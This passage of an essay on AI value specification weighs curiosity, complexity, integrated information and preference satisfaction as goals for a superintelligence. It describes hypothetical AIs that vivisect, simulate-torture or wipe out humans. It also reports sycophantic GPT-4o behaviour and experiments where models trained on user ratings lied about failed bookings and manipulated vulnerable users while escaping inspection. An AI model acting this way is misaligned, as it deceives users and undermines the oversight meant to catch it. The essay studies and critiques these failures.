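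The best reply is that the AI's interest in humanity needn't keep declining, because a living civilisation continually produces things that no existing record contains. An observer who had copied every book, brain and building in 1700 would have had no jazz, no theory of evolution and no chess computers. This would give Musk's AI a reason to prefer a living civilisation to a sealed archive, even though the two tied under Benthall's last formula.

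But the AI has to learn something from the new material, and, as with static, unpredictability isn't enough. A meteorologist can't predict the exact weather a month from now, yet she may learn nothing about how weather works from another month of it. A superintelligence might regard our next thousand years of songs and elections in the same way. It might keep learning from human culture, or it might grasp the general pattern within a week. Musk needs it to keep learning for as long as people exist, and he has given no argument that it would.

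### Studying people without leaving them free

Even an AI that was permanently interested in humans might not treat them well. Alexander notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies usually fare badly.

A curious AI might find suffering at least as informative as flourishing. Alexander suggests that it could let half of humanity's eight billion people flourish and make the other four billion suffer as a control group. Splitting people equally would make the comparison most precise if they varied equally within each group.

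Curious people are drawn to disasters too. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that Musk thinks AI will "most likely" be good for us, but would want to be there to see it even if it weren't. There's nothing wicked in that, but it shows that a person can find an outcome interesting and still think it terrible, whereas an AI that was only curious wouldn't think it terrible.

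A curious AI also wouldn't need most of us. Alexander thinks it might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and use simulations for the rest. If the AI wanted to measure an average, such as how people respond to grief, the error would shrink with the square root of the number of people it studied. With 10,000 people, the error is about 1% of the normal variation between individuals. Studying all eight billion would reduce it to about 0.001%, so keeping everybody else would add little precision. Musk could reply that cities, markets and languages need large populations, and that captives don't behave as free people do. Both points are correct and would give the AI a reason to leave some societies alone. But Mowshowitz doubts that leaving humans alone to see what happens would be the most interesting option, and a researcher would normally want to intervene in some societies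 to compare them with the rest.

A curious AI might have no reason to keep humans alive if it could simulate them. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals because they were inconvenient, and run many crude simulations along with a few detailed ones. The crude ones could resemble the computer game SimCity, whose citizens have little more to them than preferences about traffic. Whether the people in the detailed ones were conscious would matter morally, but an AI that valued only curiosity would have no reason to care.

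The prediction depends on simulating people taking less energy than keeping them alive, which wasn't true in 2023. At the xAI launch, Musk said that a good novelist uses about ten watts of higher brain power, while ten megawatts of computer chips couldn't write a better novel. If simulating a mind also took a million times as much power as the brain uses, simulating all eight billion of us would take about 80,000 terawatts, nearly half of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI that wanted to find out what people do would then use far less energy by observing living people than by simulating them.

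Musk himself expected the penalty to fall as researchers came to understand the problem, which would weaken this defence. An AI that wants to know only how populations behave in general may also need no more than a crude simulation, which leaves out most of what a brain does. The defence works best for an AI that wants to know what we in particular will do next, since the only way to find out may be to let us do it.

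In the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares object more broadly that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because "happy, healthy, free humans" aren't an efficient way to pursue and produce truths. People sleep, play and raise children, and they need farmland and a breathable atmosphere. Even if human brains were useful for research, the AI could get more research out of them by taking away everything else in people's lives. A machine maximising logical depth might similarly use human brains to compute something unrelated to humanity.

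An AI that wants as much truth as it can get wouldn't spare us just because doing so takes few resources. A billionth of the Sun's output is still about 400,000 terawatts, and such an AI would leave it to us only if that produced more truth than the best alternative use. Our needing so little would help a great deal if the AI also cared about us slightly, or if it stopped once it had learned enough. Musk asks for maximal curiosity, which rules out the second possibility.

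He gave Patel the example of humans, who could have exterminated chimpanzees, a less intelligent species, but have set up protected areas for them instead. Patel had already observed that humans, who are also trying to understand the universe, aren't helping chimpanzees to expand. Chimpanzees are also endangered, and curious scientists have experimented on them in laboratories as well as watching them in forests. Many people who campaigned to end those experiments did so out of sympathy, even though the experiments were producing knowledge.

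### Curiosity alongside other values

An AI that valued truth, beauty and curiosity, as Musk now proposes, wouldn't have to sacrifice everything to one value, but none of the three includes concern for anyone's welfare. Patel made the related point on the Dwarkesh Podcast that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were good at discovering truths. Musk answered that they were stuck in a system they couldn't escape, and gave the example of the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who had wanted to go to the moon. But however trapped von Braun was, his respect for the laws of physics didn't help the concentration-camp prisoners who built his V-2 rockets, thousands of whom died.

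Curiosity could be a good addition to an AI that also cared about people. Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, provided it isn't the whole plan for making the AI safe. A curious AI that cared about us might take more trouble to find out what we need and would probably be better company. But the care would protect us, and it would have to outweigh everything the AI could learn by ignoring it. The designers would also have to decide what caring about people involves, which is the choice Musk hoped to avoid.

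Alexander observes that Musk didn't really avoid choosing the AI's goal in 2023, because choosing curiosity is still choosing a goal, only indirectly and irreversibly. He also notes that if goals flip as easily as Musk fears, curiosity could flip too, producing an AI that prefers moon dust to cities. Musk's point that physics has no opposite doesn't help here, because an AI can know the facts without wanting to learn more.

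Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people. Musk now regards control over a vastly superior intelligence as impossible, so he wouldn't think he was giving up any control by making an AI curious instead. Mowshowitz credits him for admitting this but notes that he still plans to build one. If Musk is right that nobody will be able to correct such an AI, its initial values have to be good enough to last, which makes it more important that they include some concern for the people it finds interesting.

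## Complex futures without experience, or full of suffering

A curious AI with no concern for anyone's welfare might keep people alive but miserable, or replace them with machines that feel nothing. Either outcome could still score high for complexity or interestingness, because the usual definitions don't include experience or welfare.

### A society with nobody in it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the second possibility in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He supposes that people copy their minds into computers and then compete in an economy that nobody controls. Each copy starts as a whole person, but one that can rent programs to do arithmetic or phrase its thoughts no longer needs those skills itself. If the specialised programs are better and cheaper, the copies that delegate most will drive out the rest. Eventually the economy might consist of programs buying services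 from one another, with nothing left that resembles a person and perhaps nothing that has experiences.

Such a society could still make discoveries and build machines far more intricate than ours. Bostrom called it uninhabited because it would contain nobody whose welfare mattered. In *Takeoff & Takeover*, Raemon (2022) quotes a later version of the passage, which ends with "A Disneyland with no children".

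In Bostrom's other scenario, the minds survive but competition removes everything that gives no competitive advantage. Humour, music, games and love all take time. He suspects that people do many of these things partly to display abilities that are hard to fake, and future competitors may find more efficient ways to prove their abilities. They would then work all the time without enjoying it.

The uninhabited society would score well on several of the proposed measures. Its products would take a lot of computation to create, so they could have great logical depth. An outside observer could make years of compression progress by studying it, and a program that rewards novelty would find new inventions there every day.

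Anything able to run such an economy might have to be conscious, in which case complexity would at least be a good sign of consciousness. But the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram has given a reason to think that sophisticated computation is far too common to be much of a sign of anything. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he proposed that almost all processes whose behaviour isn't obviously simple carry out equally sophisticated computations. One of his examples, Rule 110, is a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so a table with eight entries gives the whole rule. Wolfram's assistant Matthew Cook proved that this row can carry out any computation, given the right starting pattern.

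If Wolfram's conjecture is right, a storm or a turbulent river may compute at the same level as a brain. But a river isn't planning anything, even if it could in theory carry out any computation, so we would need something other than sophisticated computation to tell a civilisation from the weather. Wolfram thinks the details of our particular history distinguish us.

### Simple goals and intricate machinery

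Someone might still hope that an AI with the wrong goal would produce a rich universe by accident. One reader made this case in reply to Wei Dai's story about the alien who longs to fill the universe with orgasmium, pointing out that simple goals often have elaborate results. Organisms that in effect try only to leave many offspring have produced immense diversity, and the goal of winning at Go has produced intricate programs. Filling the universe with orgasmium would require travel between galaxies, nuclear fusion, molecular engineering and perhaps the conquest of other civilisations.

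Other commenters answered that he was confusing complexity with difficulty. If there is a finite list of possible outcomes, a program can go through the list, score each outcome by the goal and print the winner. Therefore

K(best outcome) ≤ K(list of outcomes) + K(goal) + c,

where c is a small constant. The program might take longer than the age of the universe, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A simple goal and a simple list therefore give a simple best outcome, however hard it is to bring about.

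One commenter offered the four-colour theorem as a counterexample. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. It is easy to state, but its known proofs are very complicated. Another commenter replied that a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, so the proof it printed would have low complexity. That proof could still have great logical depth, because the search would take so long. The reader who expected elaborate results was therefore wrong about complexity but may have been right about logical depth.

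He also rightly pointed out that a simple problem can have solutions with high Kolmogorov complexity. "Find a number whose sine is zero" has infinitely many solutions, and most are huge multiples of π that take many bits to write down. His main opponent retreated to the claim that no simple problem has *only* complex solutions. But in a real galaxy, the list of possible outcomes isn't simple, because it depends on where all the stars are. A civilisation that conquered the galaxy would have to adapt to those positions, and recording how it did so would take a lot of information.

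Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* describes how a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would behave after it has taken over. At first it devotes a lot of resources to research, looking for better ways to harvest stars and bend wire. As the improvements get smaller, it spends less time on research and more on production. At every stage it repeats the best method it has found. It might not make any paperclips until a long period of harvesting is over, but after that nothing new ever has to happen.

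The repetition adds little complexity, as some invented figures show. Suppose the machine's final factory takes 10¹⁸ bits to describe, and it builds one around each of 10¹¹ stars. Stating the number of copies takes about 37 bits. Giving each factory's location and local adjustments might take 100 bits per star, or 10¹³ bits in total, which is a hundred-thousandth of the factory's description. The whole galaxy is barely more complex than one factory. If each star instead had its own civilisation, as complex as the factory and unrelated to the others, the total would be 10²⁹ bits.

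Evolution is the reader's best example, but a single AI may not produce similar diversity. Living things became diverse because countless lineages competed, each adapting to different conditions, and no one planned the result. An AI with no rivals could pick the best design. If many AIs competed, they might well become as varied as living things, but they might also form Bostrom's uninhabited economy.

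In either case, the variety would be a means to something else. Arbital describes a similar problem with freedom. Freedom often makes people happier, but a powerful agent that cared only about happiness would have no lasting reason to protect it, because the agent could produce more happiness by making many brains and setting them to maximum happiness. Likewise, an AI that needed variety only to solve problems would drop it once the problems were solved.

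An AI with complicated goals might still produce nothing worthwhile. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Nate Soares illustrates this with an engineer who doubts that an AI's values will be simple and is pleased, because he values complexity. The AI then burns every human for fuel, along with the aliens it meets, and fills galaxies with shows in which vaguely human-shaped puppets dance to satisfy abstract drives it picked up in training. No two of the puppets' utterances are alike, and many depend chaotically on small details of the surroundings, so the shows are complex in the technical sense. But nobody is watching them, since the AI never had feelings and has long since had itself taken apart to make room for more shows.

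Soares would count it as a success if strange artificial minds, rather than humans, had fun in ways he could hardly understand. He compares a future with no one to enjoy it to an empty gallery, and a future with such minds to a gallery with a visitor who can appreciate the art. He also denies that intelligent beings will automatically come to care about one another's enjoyment. In another of his parables, travellers from Earth meet a horde of drones who serve an ant queen. The queen is sentient, but she would happily kill the travellers for their resources, and the drones explain that respect for all sentient life is a human peculiarity.

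A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* set out the opposing view of people who are more willing to see AI inherit the universe. On this view, paperclips and endlessly repeated patterns are unrealistic examples that make the AI's future seem sterile by assumption. The processes that shape an AI's desires might instead give it wants as strange and varied as those of any evolved species. Soares replied that he had written the puppet shows to answer this objection. The commenter thought the story persuades people mainly because the puppets still sound silly and the AI kills everyone along the way.

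To test this, suppose the AI harms nobody and builds its puppet shows in galaxies that would otherwise have stayed lifeless. Without the massacre, most of the horror is gone, but the shows still seem to add no value. Making them more varied or less silly doesn't help unless somebody experiences them.

Much of the dispute is therefore about which kind of complexity matters. Wei Dai's reader meant the complexity of the machinery needed to reach a goal, while his critics meant the number of bits needed to specify the result. One of them added that people value the complexity of conscious minds and their societies, not that of technology built by unconscious optimisers. If he was right, we can't judge how good a future is from its complexity without knowing which parts of it are conscious.

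### Integrated information

Tononi and Koch (2015) observe that we usually attribute consciousness to others if they can tell us what they feel, or if they look and behave much as we do. We are less sure about infants, badly injured patients and animals unlike ourselves. These clues might be useless for judging whether machines in the distant future are conscious.

Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist, has proposed a formula instead. His integrated information theory holds that a system is conscious if its parts affect one another so thoroughly that we can't divide it into nearly independent pieces. The theory's measure of this is Φ (phi), and a higher Φ means more consciousness. There are several versions. Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, gives a simplified one:

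1. Divide the system into two parts, A and B.
2. Hold the current state of B fixed, set A at random, and measure how many bits of uncertainty this creates in the next state of B. Do the same in the other direction and add the two numbers.
3. Repeat this for every possible division, and find the one that gives the lowest total relative to the size of the smaller part. The total for that division is Φ.

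If two cells each hold a 0 or a 1 and copy each other at every step, randomising either one creates one bit of uncertainty in the other, so Φ is two bits. If each cell copies only itself, Φ is zero, and it is still zero for a million such cells holding a million random bits. Φ therefore avoids one fault of Kolmogorov complexity, which can be high for a heap of unrelated parts.

Tononi expects Φ to be high in the human brain and lower in organs such as the pancreas. Aaronson accepts that Φ may be a good guide to which parts of the brain produce consciousness, and that a high Φ may even be necessary for consciousness. But he shows that if a high Φ were sufficient, some very dull machines would be conscious.

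One of his machines takes a list of n numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial, and outputs the polynomial's values at n different points. Almost any change to the input changes nearly all the output. CD and DVD players use the same mathematics to recover data from scratched discs. The encoding spreads the information out, so damage to any one place doesn't destroy it.

Aaronson has to adjust the machine slightly, because every division of the original ties for the lowest relative score and the definition doesn't say which one to use. He computes only the first half of the outputs and repeats each of them. The parts now share less information, but Φ has a definite and very large value,

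Φ = (n/2) × log₂ p,

where p is a prime number larger than n, and the machine does all its arithmetic with remainders after division by p. That's half of all the information the machine holds. With n = 10¹⁴, Φ comes to more than 2 × 10¹⁵ bits, which Aaronson thinks exceeds any plausible figure for a human brain. He also notes how odd it is that he had to reduce the machine's integration to give it a high score.

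Aaronson answers the possible objection that a physical machine can't connect every part directly to every other. He says it doesn't have to, because engineers know how to build networks in which each logic gate has only about three connections but every large group of gates still affects nearly all the others. Packing the wires into ordinary space is difficult, but the brain has the same problem.

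In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson quotes and answers a 14-page rebuttal in which Tononi agrees that such a network would be conscious. Tononi thinks that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. An XOR gate outputs a 1 if its two inputs differ and a 0 if they match. The Φ of a grid grows with the square root of the number of gates, so a grid with 10²⁴ gates would have a Φ of very roughly 10¹². If the same gates were arranged in a single line, Φ would stay tiny however many there were. Pruss (2024) points out in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory* that the grid's Φ is still proportional to the square root of the number of gates even if every gate stays at 0 forever.

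Tononi argues that common sense shouldn't decide the matter, since it once led people to believe that the Sun went round the Earth. Aaronson replies that clear cases are how we know what a word refers to. If a new thermometer gives a lower reading for boiling water than for ice, we replace the thermometer. He thinks that if a theory doesn't rate people as more conscious than DVD players, it's a theory of something other than consciousness.

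Tononi also cites the cerebellum as evidence for his theory. It has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, but its modules have few connections with one another, which suggests a low Φ. Removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness, whereas removing the cortex eliminates consciousness. Aaronson asks how Tononi knows that the cerebellum isn't conscious separately, without the rest of the brain noticing. If we can't assume that a grid of XOR gates is unconscious, we can't assume that the cerebellum is unconscious either.

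A third argument starts from the experience of looking at a blank wall. Tononi says this experience has a rich structure, because we immediately see each point as left of some points, above others, and near to or far from the rest. He argues that something physical must produce this structure, and that the connections in a grid have the same form. Aaronson answers that we also see structure in a rope, where every point is to the left or right of every other, yet under the theory a line of logic gates isn't conscious. He adds that our having an experience when we see a wall doesn't show that the wall has experiences.

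Aaronson, in *Integrated Information Theory*, objects to a theory that gives a little consciousness to most things and a vast amount to an arbitrary few. He doesn't object to panpsychism, the view that some degree of consciousness exists almost everywhere. Tononi's group has defended its general approach in Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021), *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, which argues that science isn't limited to accounting for objective properties such as behaviour. That's a fair defence of looking for a theory of experience, but it isn't a reason to choose integrated information theory.

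Nobody can check whether a grid is conscious, so Tononi could still be right. But maximizing Φ would be very risky. An AI with that goal would have no reason to keep brains when simple networks score higher, and unless Tononi is right, it would fill the galaxy with error-correcting circuits that feel nothing.

According to the theory, when several systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* points out that if the members of a group communicated so intensely that the group's Φ exceeded their own, the group would become conscious and its members would stop being conscious. An AI could therefore raise a society's Φ by connecting people more and more closely until, according to the theory, none of them experienced anything.

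It's also unclear why more Φ should mean more value. One response in Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* raises the question of what an amount of consciousness is. A grid with ten times your Φ wouldn't have ten times as many experiences, and sounds wouldn't seem ten times as loud to it. Even if the grid were conscious, we'd need to know what its experience was like before deciding whether to want more of it.

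### Counting neurons

Some people who compare the interests of different animals use the number of neurons as a measure of moral weight, meaning how much one animal's welfare should count compared with another's. Adam Shriver of the research organisation Rethink Priorities examined this practice in *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* (2022).

Scientists can measure neuron counts fairly accurately, and the counts put many animals in a plausible order. A honeybee has about a million neurons, a chicken about 220 million and a human about 86 billion, so if moral weight were proportional to neuron count, one person would count for about 390 chickens. Shriver considers three arguments for using neuron counts. Animals with more neurons tend to be more intelligent, and more intelligent animals may have more moral weight. More neurons might also produce more consciousness,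 or more intense pleasure and pain. Finally, some morally important abilities may require a brain of at least a certain size.

He finds problems with all three. The link between neurons and intelligence is loose, and so is the link between intelligence and moral weight, since being good at mathematics doesn't make a toothache hurt more. The idea that each extra neuron adds a little more feeling doesn't fit well with what we know about brains, because many neurons have little to do with pain or pleasure. There is also no good evidence that neuron counts reliably predict the abilities that matter for welfare.

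Tononi's figures for the cerebellum illustrate the second problem. If they're right, about four-fifths of a person's neurons are in a part of the brain that surgeons can remove with little effect on consciousness. The African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, but nearly all of them are in its cerebellum. Counting only neurons in the cortex would rank people above elephants again, but it would also rank some whales above people and give bees, which have no cortex, a score of zero.

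Shriver concludes that neuron counts shouldn't be the only measure of moral weight, though we can't dismiss them entirely. He would combine them with evidence about whether an animal has abilities that matter for its welfare. This is sensible for a charity choosing between chickens and fish, because the charity has only a few kinds of animal to compare and can't redesign them. But if a powerful AI tried to maximise the number of neurons, it would presumably grow them in vats. It would also ignore any conscious being that ran on computer chips.

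A chicken has the same number of neurons whether it lives in a cramped cage or a garden. At best, the count indicates how much the chicken's welfare matters, and we have to find out separately whether its life is going well.

### Torment as complex as joy

Complexity measures leave out the same information, for example about simulated people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that an AI might predict human behaviour by running simulations detailed enough to be conscious. It could expose the simulated people to terrible experiences to see how they reacted, then delete them. He called this mind crime. The AI might do it out of curiosity rather than cruelty, like Alexander's superintelligence.

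Suppose the simulation records how each moment feels to a person as a number from −10 to 10. Reversing the sign of every number turns the record of a joyful life into the record of a dreadful one. A program that does this might be 200 bits long, and running it again restores the original. So the Kolmogorov complexities of the two records can differ by only about 200 bits, although each record might contain trillions of bits. Because the program is also fast, the slow growth law implies that if one record is deep, the other must be about as deep.

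Real feelings can't be reversed, as a number can, without changing the rest of a life. People in agony think and act differently from people who are enjoying themselves, so their lives may well differ in complexity. But we have no general reason to expect happy lives to be more complex. *Anna Karenina* opens by claiming that happy families are all alike, while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. If Tolstoy was right, an AI that valued variety among families would have a reason to make them unhappy.

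The other measures have the same fault. An observer can make as much compression progress by studying suffering as by studying joy. A brain in agony may be as well integrated as a happy one, and it has the same number of neurons. A million simulated people who each suffered in a different way would score far higher for complexity than a million who were happy in exactly the same way.

A defender could reply that suffering destroys complexity, because frightened or exhausted people create less. That's often true of the people we know, but misery can also be productive, as the commenter who worried about torture under Benthall's formula suggested. An artist may work all night because nothing she makes satisfies her.

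Conscious beings alone, then, don't make a future good. In the discussion of Soares's parables, some commenters suggested that an AI with a trace of kindness might keep humanity alive, devoting perhaps a trillionth of its resources to what weaker beings want. One reader of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* wondered why it couldn't have an equally small taste for watching its enemies suffer or for exercising arbitrary power over others. A trillionth of a galaxy's resources could keep a great many people in misery. The reader thought that, from a purely selfish point of view, it might be better if such an AI killed everyone.

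### Adding a welfare term

The obvious repair is to add welfare to the formula. Let C be the complexity of a future, and let W be its total welfare, which is positive if its inhabitants' lives are good on the whole and negative if they're bad. We could then rank futures by the sum C + W or the product C × W. Here are four futures with invented scores:

| Future | C | W | C + W | C × W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
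| Random noise | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Varied torment | 60 | −50 | 10 | −3,000 |
| Varied happy lives | 60 | 50 | 110 | 3,000 |
| One blissful life, copied many times | 1 | 100 | 101 | 100 |

Both formulas rank the varied happy lives first, as most people would want. Complexity contributes to this result, because ranking by welfare alone would put the copies of one blissful life first. But only welfare separates the varied happy lives from the torment, which is equally complex.

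The sum works only while the complexity scores stay small. If a powerful AI could raise the complexity of the noise to 10,000, it would easily outscore the happy lives, and so would torment of the same complexity. As with compression progress, changing the weights wouldn't prevent this unless we also capped C.

The product handles these two cases better, since noise scores zero and more complex torment scores lower still. But an AI could keep one mildly contented person, with a W of 1, and surround him with noise until C reached 10,000. That future would score 10,000, more than three times as much as the varied happy lives. The product also gives the wrong answer for identical suffering. If we copied one life of torment until W fell to −100 while C stayed at 1, the score would be −100. The varied torment scores −3,000, although it contains half as much suffering.

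We could prevent the first result by counting only the complexity of people's lives, not of their surroundings. We could prevent the second by counting all suffering in full and giving credit for variety only among good lives. Both changes are reasonable and fit the idea that variety is one component of value. But once we make them, we use complexity only to choose between futures whose welfare is already acceptable.

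The welfare term would also be much harder to write than the complexity term. Designers would have to decide which systems are conscious, how good or bad their experiences are, and how to compare a chicken's pain with a person's. Complexity had seemed attractive as a goal partly because designers could define it without answering such questions. If they answered one wrongly, for example by treating a motionless grid of XOR gates as an ecstatic mind, the complexity term might not stop the AI from building huge numbers of these grids, since it could give each one a different pattern.

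## How preference satisfaction compares

Designers who add a welfare term to a complexity measure have to decide how good or bad every experience is. Preference satisfaction measures how closely the world matches what people or other beings want, so it leaves much of that decision to them. If a man wants a quiet life by the sea and has one, his future scores well, whatever the designers think of that life.

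Preference satisfaction already shapes most chatbots. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, notes that most developers assume, openly or not, that a system that follows human preferences will also follow human values.

### Whose preferences, and which ones

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, divides theories about what is best for a person into three kinds. On a hedonistic theory, the best life is the happiest one. On a desire-fulfilment theory, it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. On an objective list theory, some things are good or bad for us whether or not we want them. Preference satisfaction extends desire fulfilment from one life to a whole future. Preference satisfaction differs from pleasure because a preference can be satisfied without anybody feeling anything. For example, a novelist who wants people to read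 her after her death gets what she wants if they do, although she will never know.

Anyone who ranks futures by preference satisfaction has to decide whether to count only the preferences of living people or also those of future generations, animals and perhaps machines. They also have to decide which of a person's preferences to count. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories. Most might say yes if they think only of their own enjoyment, but no if they also consider the law and the writers.

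We can learn preferences by asking people or by watching what they choose. Economists call the second kind revealed preferences. AI researchers often infer them with a formula that allows for mistakes. The probability that someone makes choice c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)]),

where U is the person's utility function and β measures how reliably they choose what they prefer. Suppose tea is worth 2 to someone and coffee is worth 1. With β = 1 they pick tea 73% of the time, and with β = 5 they pick it 99.3% of the time.

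But if we reverse the signs of both β and U, the formula gives the same probabilities. So a woman who likes tea and chooses well behaves just like a woman who hates tea and reliably chooses what she hates. We reject the second explanation because we assume that people mostly try to get what they want, but their choices can't prove that assumption.

People may also want something only because they are mistaken. A man may want to drink a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. Many philosophers therefore count informed preferences, those a person would have if they knew the facts and had thought about them. These are a better guide to what is good for someone, but they are harder to observe because nobody has all the facts.

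Finally, we have to combine the preferences of different people. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about this in 1955. Suppose that every person and the AI satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, that they all share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the AI's utility function must have the form

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

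where each w is a fixed weight. The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who might turn out to be any of these people would want it that way.

In practice, developers often combine preferences more crudely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict their verdicts, and developers train the chatbot to score well with that model. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, this amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that uses the order in which each voter ranks the options and ignores how strongly they feel. Suppose 60 people prefer answer A to answer B by 1 point each, while 40 others prefer B by 10 points each. A wins the vote by 60 to 40, but Harsanyi's sum with equal weights puts A 340 points below B (60 − 400 = −340).

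### What preferences register

Choosing a version of preference satisfaction is difficult, but every version refers to particular beings and what they want. A universe of random static contains nobody who wants anything, so it scores zero however long its description is.

Preferences also distinguish good from bad. Reversing the record of a joyful life barely changes its complexity, but it turns a life someone wants into one they want to escape. For the man who wondered whether Benthall's formula would stop him stubbing his toe, preference satisfaction clearly counts stubbing it as bad, because he would rather not.

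People can confirm whether a choice satisfied their preferences, which makes small trials possible. Designers can give a weak system a thousand everyday choices, ask the people affected whether it chose well, and correct it if it didn't. Passing these trials wouldn't show that a more powerful system was safe. Similar trials wouldn't work for logical depth, because nobody could say which answers were right.

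Whether a person gets what he wants is as much a fact about the world as the length of the shortest program that describes the world, though what he wants may be subjective. So objectivity is not a reason to prefer complexity to preference satisfaction, as some people do because they think preferences are only matters of opinion.

### Changing what people want

A powerful AI can satisfy people's preferences by changing the world or by changing the preferences. Suppose someone has 100 wants, of which 60 are satisfied. The AI could help her with the other 40, which might include curing a disease and winning back a lost friend, or it could alter her brain so that she no longer has them. Both methods raise the share of her wants that are satisfied from 60% to 100%, and the second may take far fewer resources. In Arbital's terms, helping her is π₁ and altering her is π₀.

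The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have both argued that people adjust what they want to what is available to them. Someone who has never had the chance to go to school may stop wanting to, but she can be content and still have lost something.

An AI could also create new beings that are easy to please, such as simple machine minds that each want only for a switch to stay on, and whose switches are on. If we add up satisfied wants, 10²⁰ of these switch-minds score ten million times as much as ten billion people with 1,000 satisfied wants each. Averaging doesn't help, because if people get 90% of what they want and switch-minds get 100%, each new switch-mind raises the average. The designers could exclude minds this simple, but they would need a rule for what has real preferences, and the AI would then build the simplest thing that satisfied the rule.

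*Unwanted desires* (2016), a blog post addressed to the philosopher Chris Heathwood, quotes Parfit's best-known example from Heathwood's account of desire theories. Parfit offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. Every morning from then on, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will make sure you always have one. In his original version, the injections are neither pleasant nor painful. Over 50 years, you would satisfy about 18,000 extremely strong desires, but hardly anyone thinks this would improve their life.

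The drug example is an objection to theories that add up desires one by one. Parfit's remedy is to count only global preferences, which concern a life, or a large part of one, as a whole. Most people would rather not be addicted, even with a guaranteed supply, so the drug makes their lives go worse by this standard. That verdict seems right, but an AI that can create a craving for injections might also be able to create a global preference for a life of injections, in which case the remedy fails.

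A stronger rule is to judge any change by the preferences people had before it. You don't now want the drug or the brain surgery, so neither would count as an improvement. This rule excludes the worst cases, but also some good changes. A young man from a family of bigots may want never to befriend an outsider, yet be glad ten years later that he did. The rule also can't assess switch-minds by their earlier preferences, since they had none. If we counted only the preferences of people who exist now, our descendants' misery would matter only as far as we care about it.

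We could instead count only frustrated desires, and treat a satisfied desire as no better than having none. Parfit's drug and the switch-minds would then add nothing. But the best possible future would be an empty universe, because nobody would ever be disappointed.

Most of these futures are extremely dull. Defenders of complexity have a point here, because a galaxy of identical switch-minds would score very well on a simple count of satisfied wants but terribly on almost any measure of variety. But if each mind instead wanted its screen to show a different random number, the galaxy would be far more complex and hardly any better.

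### Systems trained on approval

Nobody has built an AI that can rewire people, but developers have trained many systems on human approval, which they often treat as a sign of satisfied preferences. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the GPT-4o update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes the company's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

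In testing, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and most of the automatic evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. The company hasn't said how much more sycophantic the model became, and several changes happened at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much the thumbs-up reward was to blame. It does show that users can approve of a system in a trial and its makers can still regret releasing it within days.

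Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of training on user ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, they let Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, talk to simulated users, then trained it on the users' ratings of its answers. When every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. For example, it told users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed.

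The team then made only some of the users easy to exploit. In conversations modelled on therapy, these users gave the chatbot good ratings for encouraging them to do things like take drugs, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while behaving well with everyone else. An inspector who read conversations with 50 random users would have a 36% chance of missing the exploitable ones (0.98⁵⁰). The model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

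Another of their experiments is closer to the worry about altered preferences. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the chatbot higher afterwards. The model learned to get better ratings by leaving out the dangers, so that more users would try it. Williams and colleagues admit that these users were unrealistic.

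They also tried to prevent the manipulation. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect, even when these made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better and stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking.

None of the users in these experiments were real, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The results show that this kind of reward can produce targeted manipulation, but we can't infer from them how often it happens in commercial systems.

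In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

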